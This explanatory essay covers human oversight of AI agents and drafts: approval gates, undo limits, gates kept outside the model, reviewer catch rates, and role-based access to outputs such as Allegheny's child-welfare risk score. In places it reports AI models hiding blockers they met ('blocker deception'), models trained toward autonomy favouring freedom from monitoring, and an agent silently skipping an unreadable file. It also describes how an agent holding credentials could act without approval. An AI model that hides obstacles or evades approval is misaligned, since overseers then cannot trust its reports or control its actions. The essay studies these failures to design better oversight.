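Approval of an action should be as specific as approval of a document, because a supervisor who allows one email hasn't agreed to every future email. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for setting out what agents may do, a reviewer can approve sending a particular text to one recipient, once. Sending the message uses up the permission, so another recipient or a second copy needs a new approval. The paper proves that every protected action must have a matching, unused permission. The proof assumes that all such actions pass through this mechanism, so the guarantee doesn't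 hold if an agent can take them by another route.

Approval can also be partial. Suppose the agent proposes to send an applicant a letter and to recover a $300 overpayment, and the supervisor approves the letter but rejects the recovery. *Auditable Authorization* defines the work still to be done as

P = A \ done,

where A is the set of actions that the latest decision authorises and "done" is the set already completed. Here P contains only the letter. The agent must send it, and must not abandon the whole task because the supervisor refused part of it. The refusal also rules out taking the $300 and refunding it the next day. A forbidden effect counts as a violation even if the agent later reverses it, which seems right for someone who needed the money that day.

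A reviewer who approves actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls this a *cumulative authorization failure*. In the benefits office, a supervisor might allow the agent to export a list of cases for internal statistics, and later allow it to email a report to a contractor. Each request looks reasonable, but if the report contains the exported list, the contractor now has the applicants' incomes. The paper proposes that the system keep its own record of where each file came from, without relying on the agent's account, and show the reviewer a summary of the combined effect. The reviewer then depends on the summary being right, and the paper acknowledges that summaries carry their own risks.

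### Approve first, undo later, or escalate

Asking a person before every action would be slow, and people who see too many requests start approving them by reflex. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common arrangements. An agent can wait for approval before it acts, act and then show a person the result, or run on its own until a preset trigger makes it stop and ask. Triggers include sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence.

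The choice between them depends mainly on whether the office can reverse the action and how much harm it would do if it were wrong. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, use these two dimensions to sort an agent's actions. Their gate first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person, so an action that nobody thought of in advance goes to a person by default. For the benefits office, the sorting might look like this:

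| Action | Can the office reverse it? | Harm if wrong | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag a case "documents received" | Yes | Low | Notice with an option to undo |
| Change the income on an active case | Yes, until the next payment run | High | Approval before the payment run |
| Email an appointment reminder | No | Low | Escalation on a trigger, such as a changed email address |
| Send a denial or start a payment | At best partly | High | Approval before the action |

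At a gate, nothing happens if the supervisor doesn't answer, whereas under notice with an option to undo, the action stands unless she reverses it. Notice-and-undo saves time when most actions are right and mistakes do little harm, but it is a poor choice when she may be on leave.

An undo button may also undo less than users expect. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an action as reversible only if the system can restore the earlier state by itself, so a database change that the system can roll back is reversible, but a sent email isn't. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds a middle category of *compensatable* actions, where a further action makes up for the first, and proposes that the interface clearly mark which effects it can't undo.

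Compensation can come too late. If the agent underpays an applicant by $200, the office can send the money a week later, but she will have gone a week without it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) makes this point about all compensable actions. It sorts agents' actions into five classes, R0 to R4, and by default its gate refers actions in R2 to R4 to a person. The classifier doesn't make backups, so an action may count as recoverable only because someone has promised to keep a backup. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an undo by its consequences instead of by the command, since cancelling an operation doesn't remove data that someone has already copied.

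These limits on undoing actions are the main argument for requiring approval beforehand. *Parallax* (2026), a security design for agents, saves enough information before destructive actions to roll them back, but still calls for human approval of irreversible actions that affect outside systems. Jarmak would keep that requirement permanently, however good the agent's record. The office can learn little from hundreds of harmless reminders about how well the agent handles denials, and if serious errors are rare, it may never see enough cases to show that they are rare enough.

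How well escalation works depends on what triggers it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* notes that Microsoft's Agent Framework supports agents that escalate when their own confidence falls below a threshold. That could help when the model is unsure, but the model that read a two-week pay stub as one week's pay may have been confident. A simple check of the draft against the stub would be a better trigger in that case.

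### Keeping the gate outside the model

An office that only instructs its agent never to send a denial without approval is relying on the same model whose mistakes the gate is meant to stop. The instruction is easy to add, and the agent may follow it nearly all the time, but models don't always follow such limits.

How readily a model follows an approval rule depends partly on its training. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn tested this in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (2026) by training models on different sets of written principles. Models trained to behave like a "virtuous" agent, with an emphasis on autonomy and self-worth, became more likely to endorse and show behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful system. The measures included a desire for freedom from constant human monitoring. Models trained to be subordinate to people showed these tendencies least, but they were also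 the most willing to help users with harmful requests. The researchers produced these differences deliberately, so the results don't show how often a commercial model would ignore an approval rule. They do show that training with other aims can change how far a model accepts human control.

A gate outside the model doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Zhou and colleagues recommend writing permissions as explicit rules that the surrounding software enforces, rather than in prompts. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a separate policy engine that examines each request and returns a decision, along with any obligations such as human approval. They work for SuperAgentX AI, a company in this business, but keeping the policy engine separate is ordinary security practice.

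The most important detail is who holds the credentials, the passwords or digital keys that let software act. *Guarded Commits* points out that the person who approved a change to a code base used to make it from their own login, so approval and execution happened together. An agent may instead hold the credentials while the person reviews the change on another screen, so the action can proceed without the approval. In the benefits office, the agent should be able to prepare a payment but have no access to the payment system. A separate program would hold the key and use it only when it finds a matching approval.

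### Testing whether a rejection stops anything

A diagram that includes a human approval step doesn't show that the step works. Jarmak found no strong studies showing that such steps work in general and recommends testing each one by *failure injection*, deliberately breaking parts of the system and watching what happens. The tester does this in an isolated copy of the system because a failed test on the live one would send a denial to a real applicant.

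The benefits office could create a fictional applicant, have the model draft a denial for her, and try the following:

- A supervisor rejects the denial. No letter should reach the printer by any route, including the nightly mailing run.
- Nobody answers before the deadline. The letter should stay locked and the case should move to another person.
- Someone changes one digit after approval. The new version should return to pending.
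- The tester switches off the approval service. Letters should stop.
- The tester presents an old approval for a new letter. The system should refuse it.

After each attempt, the tester checks the print queue and the payment records rather than the status on the supervisor's screen, because the screen could show "rejected" even though the letter went out. Jarmak's queue could similarly report an approval step that an action had bypassed. The tester should also approve a letter and confirm that exactly one copy goes out, since a gate that blocked everything would pass all five tests above.

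Jarmak also recommends interviewing the reviewer about the risk she thinks she is checking for. A supervisor might say she checks the letter's income limit and address, and assume the caseworker has already compared the income with the pay stub. If the caseworker assumes the supervisor makes that comparison, the gate can pass every technical test and the misread pay stub will still go through.

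## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

In the invented benefits office, reviewers caught 60% of the wrong drafts they saw. In studies of real reviewers, the figure ranges from about 14% to almost 90%.

### Replies to patients' messages

Some US hospitals have used language models since 2023 to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through an online portal. A clinician can edit and send the draft or ignore it.

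Clinicians don't use most AI-drafted replies to patient messages. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) found that staff in nine Colorado clinics used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12%. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals in New York used 19.4%. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to review. The total was more than 55,000 messages, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

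*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. The rate of use in working clinics ranged from 12% to 36%. In one study, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

These figures measure how useful clinicians found the drafts, not how many errors they caught. A clinician may ignore a correct draft because it is too long, or rewrite the greeting of another and leave a wrong dose in place. In Colorado, every reply that began as an AI draft carried a line saying that a named staff member had edited it. Since the line appeared on all of them, it isn't evidence that anyone checked the content.

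In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, radiation oncologists assessed GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented patient messages and judged that about 7% posed a risk of severe harm or death. Newer models probably write fewer such replies, but a reviewer still has to find the ones that remain.

Review also uses up much of the time that AI drafting saves. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. In one study that Hu and colleagues describe, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, replied no faster and sent longer messages.

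Researchers at Dartmouth reached a similar conclusion in 2026 from a much larger set of messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that they analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary-care physicians, and built a tool to compare AI drafts with what physicians write. The drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and failed to ask follow-up questions. When a 32-year-old woman on an acid-reflux drug wrote about constant nausea, the AI suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

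The researchers concluded that editing may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. They measured how much physicians edited, but left measuring how long the edits took to future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, said colleagues report that drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that physicians would need to edit less than 30% of a draft to benefit substantially from it.

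A draft saves time only if

V + p × E < T,

where V is the time needed to check a draft, p is the share of drafts that need repair, E is the time a repair takes, and T is the time needed to write the reply from scratch. Suppose that a reply takes 4 minutes to write, a check takes 1.5 minutes and a repair takes 3. If 40% of drafts need repair, the average is 2.7 minutes and the clinician saves time. If 90% need repair, it is 4.2 minutes and she loses time. She can still get ahead by spending less time on each check, but then she will probably catch fewer errors.

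### What happens when researchers count the catches

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask users for permission before it runs a command on their computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command.

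If reviewers in the benefits office did as badly, 44 of the 50 wrong drafts would still become wrong decisions, compared with 30 when the drafts were only advice. But the testers worked in an artificial environment where approving the command could do no damage, and a developer whose own database was at risk might check more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since the article announces that an automated check will replace most of these requests by default.

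Behaviour outside the experiment also suggests that approval becomes a habit. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users also avoid the requests. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. This resembles the benefits office, where the bypass share rises as the gate becomes more annoying.

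Reviewers of medical notes have done much better, at least with some kinds of error. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that listens to consultations and writes notes, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors may be easier than most to spot, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

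A language model's errors are usually plausible. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 AI drafts of discharge notes and found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians had each produced a final note from that draft. Five removed the false procedure, and the least experienced left it in. That catch rate is encouraging, but it comes from a single error.

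Surveys can't show how many errors reviewers miss, because doctors can report only the errors they notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use AI note-taking, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. When asked how much of the documentation they corrected, 41% said nearly all and 16% said a tenth or less. Those who corrected little may have better software or may read less carefully.

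### Why reviewers miss errors

Long sessions seem to make reviewers less careful. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Time pressure probably has a similar effect, because careful checking is slow. In simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would need an hour and a half for editing, and she has to skim if her schedule doesn't include that time.

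A reviewer who rarely finds errors has little reason to keep looking for them. In the benefits office, where 5% of drafts are wrong, there is more than a one-in-three chance that 20 drafts in a row contain no error. If a better model made one error in 200 drafts, a supervisor who reviewed 30 a day would see a wrong one about every seven working days. She would be right to trust any particular draft, but that trust would make her more likely to miss the wrong one.

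*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of such expectations on an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts against company accounts, which it could look up one line at a time. When it was told that 3% of drafts were wrong, though the true figure was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups. As the paper acknowledges, this isn't direct evidence about people, but anyone who weighs the effort of checking against the chance of finding an error has the same incentive to check less when they expect few errors.

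Fluent writing may also discourage changes. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) compared how authors edited AI-generated and human-written academic abstracts. On average, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI text. The AI abstracts may have needed less work, but authors with doctoral degrees edited them substantially more than the human ones. These more experienced writers may have seen problems that the others missed. Frequent use of AI made no significant difference.

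### The argument that review can't work

Relins and Birks argue that review of general-purpose AI has a deeper problem than tired or hurried reviewers. They start with an older type of police software that calculates one thing, such as the risk that a person will reoffend. An officer doesn't have to check the calculation, because researchers have measured how often the score is wrong. Her job is instead to add what the software doesn't know, for example that the person has just entered treatment.

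A language model that summarises a case file takes over the reading and weighing that the officer would otherwise do herself. This is why they claim that she can check the summary only if she already knows the right analysis, which makes the model redundant, or if she redoes the work. A police force can therefore save her time or keep a meaningful check, but it can't fully do both.

Relins and Birks add that the quality of the writing won't help a reviewer spot errors. In experiments they cite, with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Asking a model to justify its answer doesn't solve the problem either, because its stated reasons often don't match the process that produced the answer. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate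 it for particular police tasks.

But the argument holds only if knowing an answer and writing it down are the same work. The physician who asked about pregnancy probably thought of the question at once, and a good draft would have saved her the typing. Burdick's colleagues report that drafts save typing on short messages.

Checking an answer can also take far less work than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but multiplying them to check the answer takes an instant. The supervisor can catch the misread pay stub just by comparing two dates, and a lawyer can find out whether a cited case exists without redoing the research.

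A partial check can catch some errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught none of 25 defective drafts when it could look up no lines, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Most organisations will settle for a partial check, and they should then stop describing the result as fully verified.

Relins and Birks raise a good objection to the case for low-effort checks, which is that a summary can mislead even when every statement in it is true. A caseworker could confirm each date and amount in a summary of a family's finances, but she would have to read the file to notice that the summary gives a temporary job too much weight.

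Their argument is about whether a reviewer *can* find an error. Anthropic's testers could see the full text of clearly dangerous commands and still approved most of them. Review saves time only if outputs are quick to check, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone checks them.

### What drafts leave out

A reviewer can find false statements by looking up each claim in the draft, but to find omissions she has to start with the source and check whether each important item appears in the draft. This takes longer, and the draft contains no cue to do it.

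AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and Litvak had created the other seven by deleting information.

Not every omission is a mistake. The audit of emergency discharge notes found six omissions in the 50 AI drafts. Of the 36 notes that the six physicians had written by hand for the same cases, 21 left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers took this as a sign that most of the missing details weren't critical to safety. A reviewer therefore needs some idea of what a complete document contains, as well as access to the source.

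Agents can also fail to report problems they met during a task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

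Suppose an applicant sends the benefits office two pay stubs and the agent can't open the second. It calculates her income from the first and drafts a letter without mentioning the problem. Every figure in the letter matches a real document, so a supervisor who checks the letter line by line will approve it. Instructing the agent to report such problems would help, but the office shouldn't depend on that alone. Ordinary software could record which files the agent opened and show the supervisor any it didn't open.

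### Planting test errors

An office can measure its catch rate by planting errors, as Anthropic did. It could add wrong drafts about fictional applicants to the supervisors' queue and block those letters from going out even if somebody approves them. A count of real corrections can't give the catch rate because it leaves out the errors that nobody found.

The office would need a fairly large number of planted errors. If supervisors caught 12 out of 20, the measured rate would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%. If they caught 120 out of 200, the interval would be 53% to 67%. The planted errors should also resemble the model's real ones. A supervisor who catches every letter with an absurd income may still miss one with a wrong but plausible income. Litvak notes the same uncertainty about how planted errors compare with those in real papers.

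Planting errors might improve checking as well as measure it, since supervisors would see mistakes more often and expect to find them. This idea fits a result in *Counting the Bandages*, where the AI reviewer checked less when it expected few errors. That result isn't evidence that the method works on people.

### Adding a second reviewer

Real reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If their misses were unrelated, two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%. Suppose, as before, that 9 of the 45 wrong drafts that reach review involve a second job that appears nowhere in the file. The first reviewer catches 27, which is three-quarters of the 36 errors that anyone could find. If the second reviewer catches three-quarters of the 9 findable errors that the first missed, together they catch about 34 of the 45, or 75%.

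A different kind of reviewer may help more than another person with the same documents. Anthropic ran its automated check on the commands it had shown to the testers, with these results:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human reviewers caught. Adding the reviewers to the check would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because they caught 6 of the 116 commands that it missed. If their catches had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those commands.

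Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the check wrongly blocked, and a check that blocked everything would score 100% on this test. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The benefits office should have software check first for errors with a recognisable form, such as a mismatch between a pay period and the dates on a stub, and save the supervisor's attention for cases that require judgement.

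Litvak's results also support combining different systems, since the reviewers together found 22 more errors than the best one alone. But he didn't count false alarms, and each added reviewer can raise more that someone has to check.

### Limiting the workload

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that shorter sessions would help, but limiting the number of requests could at best keep reviewers near their early rate of 17%, which is still poor. How substantial each request is may matter more. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. Some of those users probably changed their minds or preferred another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors. It does show that the same users will push back when the decision is substantial.

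An office could apply this by asking supervisors for one decision on a whole case instead of separate clicks for the income, the address and the letter. It also has to allow enough time for that decision, because a daily quota based on how quickly supervisors currently approve drafts would force them to skim.

### Using a checklist

Checklists are an obvious way to catch omissions because they list what an output should contain. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI system for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them with a standard form. The form covered accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and the physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected.

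The pilot was designed to develop a way to assess notes, so it doesn't show whether physicians catch more errors with a form than without one. A badly designed list could make things worse if supervisors ticked "income checked" as automatically as Anthropic's testers approved commands. An item is harder to complete without looking if it requires an answer from the source. For example, the benefits office could ask the supervisor to enter the first and last dates on the pay stub, which she would have to open the document to find.

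## Who should see an output, and when?

A supervisor may read the model's income figure before she copies two dates from a pay stub, and the figure could affect how she reads the stub. With role-restricted visibility, the benefits office could hide the figure until she has worked out her own. It could also permanently hide parts of the output from staff who have no use for them.

### Access by role

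Suppose the model produces four fields for each application: a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of a payment error, the reasons for its recommendation, the sources it used and a draft letter. An analyst monitors the model's accuracy, a caseworker makes the decision, and the applicant has to live with it. The office might give them this access:

| Field | Analyst | Caseworker | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
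| Score | Yes, without the applicant's name | After recording her own income figure | On request, after the decision |
| Reasons | Yes, without the applicant's name | After recording her own income figure | With the decision |
| Sources | Document types and dates only | Always | Always |
| Draft letter | No | After recording her own income figure | Approved version only |

When someone opens a case, the software identifies her role from her login, checks what stage the case has reached and sends only the fields that the table allows. A front-desk clerk gets nothing because that role isn't in the table.

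This check runs outside the model, for the same reason the review gate does. A chat assistant should have the same access as the person using it, because it can't reveal a score it never received.

One field can also reveal another. A draft denial reveals the recommendation, and a reason such as "unusually high error risk" reveals the approximate score, so the caseworker gets all three at the same time.

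These rules keep outputs away from people who can't judge them, such as the clerk, who has neither the pay stub nor the training to question a draft denial. The rules also keep a score from influencing later decisions it wasn't built for. A score of 18 here predicts a payment error, perhaps because the applicant works irregular hours, but a fraud investigator who saw it might take it as a sign of dishonesty.

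### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has applied such a rule since August 2016. When someone reports possible child neglect, a call screener enters the details, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to calculate a score from 1 to 20. The current version estimates the risk that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The screener and her supervisor use the score and the caller's account to decide whether to investigate.

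Only those two people can see the score, and investigators and courts can't, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The county was then considering changing this policy, but Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) again stated that no investigator or caseworker ever sees the score, so it can't affect their findings or a decision to remove a child.

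The rule follows advice from two ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, whose review appears in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). They recommended giving scores only to suitably trained people who need the information to protect children. They worried about stigma, since a family might suffer for something that never happens, and about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In the department's reply, *Ethical Analysis* (2017), the county agreed to limit access to trained workers who directly need the score.

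Another good reason for the rule is that the tool predicts removals. If investigators and judges saw a high score and became more willing to remove the child, the score would help cause the outcome it predicted, and the tool would look more accurate than it was.

Even the screener doesn't always see the score. If it is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, her screen shows "high-risk protocol" and the software preselects an investigation. If it is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7, her screen shows "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects dismissal. Supervisors can override either choice and regularly do. Hiding the score probably doesn't weaken its influence, because she can infer the range from the label and the preselected option works as a recommendation.

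### What the evaluations found

Researchers at Stanford compared about 31,000 children referred before the tool's introduction with about 34,000 referred afterwards. According to the county's 2019 document, the share of children investigated didn't rise significantly, but investigators more often either found a family that needed help or received another report about the child within 60 days. The investigators hadn't seen the scores, so a high score can't have persuaded them to open a case, which made this a fairer test of the tool. The evaluation found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, though it could have detected only a large change.

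Stanford's second evaluation, summarised in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), found that investigations had shifted from lower-risk to higher-risk children. The probability that an investigation led to an open case fell by 20%. It fell almost as much, by 18.4%, for abuse reports, which the county must investigate regardless of the tool's prediction, so other changes in the county probably explain most of the fall. The pandemic also began during the period studied.

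Findings on racial disparities depend on what the researchers compared. The county's 2024 review cites a study in which, among the highest-risk reports, the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the tool's introduction. Two of the study's authors had helped to build the tool. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, a 2022 Associated Press report, describes research which found that the tool, acting alone, would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported, compared with about half of the other children. Both results can be right, because screeners often disagree with the tool.

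These evaluations do not test the access rule itself. They cannot show how investigators would have reacted to the scores, because investigators never saw them, either before or after the tool was introduced.

Some related evidence suggests that workers aren't easily swayed by scores. During the tool's first year, a fault caused it to display some wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) draws on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and didn't account for the context.

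On the other hand, some Allegheny screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool. And a screener who has just spoken to the caller can use what they heard to question a wrong score, while an investigator who reads the score before meeting the family has no such information.

### Recording a judgement first

Hiding an output for a few minutes is a milder restriction than hiding it permanently. A caseworker, for example, records an answer before seeing the model's, and can then revise her own. This is meant to prevent *anchoring*, in which the first figure a person sees pulls her judgement towards it.

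Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the timing of AI advice with 199 online workers. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

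When the advice was wrong, participants who saw it immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. The three delaying designs raised this to 27%, still well below the 49% for participants with no AI. The researchers pooled the three designs and found no significant differences among them, so the result doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple wait.

Across all the questions, with right and wrong advice combined, the two groups scored about the same, 56% with immediate advice and 57% with delayed advice. The participants who waited must have lost about as much by ignoring good advice as they gained by resisting bad advice. They also found the delaying designs more complex. Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

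In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues ran a similar test with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the image, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them.

| | AI shown immediately | Diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
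| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
| Images for which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only for findings on which radiologists usually agree.

The radiologists who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's rarely changed it, revising only 70 of 10,560. Those 70 were about 5% of the diagnoses where the AI disagreed with them. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion after such a disagreement. They seem to have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's.

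Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the table, committing first gained 4 points when the AI was wrong and lost 2 when it was right. At those rates, it would reduce total errors only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. In the benefits office, where 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, it would prevent 2 errors and cause 19. The differences in this small experiment are too uncertain to treat as real rates for caseworkers, but the arithmetic shows why an office with a fairly accurate model should worry about staff ignoring good advice.

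Newer trials have not settled whether physicians should see an AI's opinion before or after forming their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians who made a diagnosis before consulting an AI agent ended up agreeing with it more than physicians who used it throughout, the opposite of what anchoring would predict. But the first group had five specialists, while the second had three specialists and three residents, so seniority may explain some of the difference, and agreeing with the agent is not the same as relying on it.

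The evidence for this control is thin. The largest experiment cited here used online workers and pictures of food, and the two with detailed results for professionals had 19 and 11 participants. None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary work, when a busy caseworker might start typing in any number just to unlock the draft.

The benefits office could still use the method where it adds little work. The office could ask the caseworker for one figure, the applicant's monthly income, and have software compare her answer with the model's. If the two differ, as they would for the misread pay stub, the case goes to a second person. This doesn't depend on the caseworker changing her mind, which the radiologists rarely did. Fogliato and colleagues suggest similar variations, such as reviewing only the disagreements or asking a second radiologist about them.

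The extra time needed may be greater than in the radiology experiment. Radiologists have to read the image anyway, but a caseworker who would otherwise have accepted the model's figure now has to calculate one.

### Verified professionals

AI companies can also restrict outputs by the user's role. A security researcher testing her own company's server may need the same attack code a criminal would use to break into it. A filter that checks only the content has to block the code for both of them or allow it for both.

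Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, safeguards block or limit some outputs in real time, but users in certain fields can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. The policy lists a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, each with its own eligibility criteria. Accepted users must still follow the rest of the policy, which forbids breaking into a system without its owner's authorisation.

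Unless a system verifies who is asking through a check outside the conversation, the model has to guess. The 41 models that Flathers and colleagues tested gave drug doses far more often in answers to clinicians than to patients, a distinction that US medical-device law also draws. But the only evidence that a user was a clinician was the wording of the question, and anyone can imitate medical shorthand.

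Verification checks who the user is, not how they use each output. A verified researcher can misuse what she receives, lose control of her account or pass the output to someone else. A capable independent researcher may also struggle to prove that she qualifies. Anthropic's policy reports no results for either programme, so it doesn't show how much misuse they prevent or how many legitimate users they turn away. The programmes also don't make outputs more accurate, so a verified biologist can still receive a wrong answer.

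### Copied outputs

An access rule limits who can read a field in the database, but not what they do with the information afterwards. An Allegheny screener could mention a high score in her notes or on the phone to the investigator. The caseworker in the benefits office could paste the model's reasons into an email to the front desk.

Software can reduce this by logging who opens each field and keeping scores out of any document that moves to the next stage. The office can also include the rule in its tests by logging in as each role and searching for a fictional applicant's score. Software can't stop colleagues from telling each other a score, so the rule works best for preventing routine exposure, where every investigator sees every score by default. It is still useful for that even if a few scores leak.

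### Scores that families can't contest

The people whom the scores describe raise a more serious objection. When the Associated Press investigated in 2022, families in Allegheny County and their lawyers couldn't find out the families' scores. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents there, told reporters that families should have the right to everything in their file. A later AP story, carried by ABC 17 News, described the Hackneys, who were trying to regain custody of their daughter. They couldn't question any score the tool had given them because officials wouldn't disclose it.

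The county's partial answer is that the court doesn't see the score either, so nobody can use it as evidence against the parents, and the parents can contest what the investigators found. But the score may be the reason the investigators investigated them.

The score may also be wrong in a way that only the family could notice. A mother, for example, would know at once that an arrest record belonged to somebody else. The county acknowledges in its 2019 document that the tool can miss records if a person appears in the database under two identities. In an early survey, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and screeners can report such scores.

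*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, adds that families can't change some of the factors behind the score, which leaves them no meaningful recourse. The county replies that scores aren't permanent and that the tool loses access to old reports once the law requires their deletion. This helps families whose records eventually clear, but it doesn't give them a way to correct a mistake now.

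Secrecy also makes the system harder for outsiders to improve. The ACLU had access to county data, and ACLU of Florida reports that the audit found that building the tool or presenting its results to screeners differently might have reduced discrimination without meaningfully changing the tool's accuracy.

Unlike Allegheny, Larimer County in Colorado planned to share scores with families if it adopted a similar tool it was testing in 2022. One of its managers called it "unethical not to share". Anthropic's policy requires users to tell people when AI contributed to certain high-risk decisions about them, but doesn't require users to show them a score.

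A parent could easily misread a score of 18 out of 20 as a 90% chance of losing her child. In the county's historical data, courts placed about half of the highest-risk children in foster care within two years when the county investigated. A score therefore needs an explanation of what it predicts and how often it is wrong.

The agency can avoid much of the conflict by setting a separate rule for each role. It can hide a score from investigators without hiding it from parents, just as the applicant in the benefits office can see reasons that the front desk can't. The agency could show parents the records behind the score as soon as it decides to investigate, let them correct any errors, and give them the score when the investigation ends.

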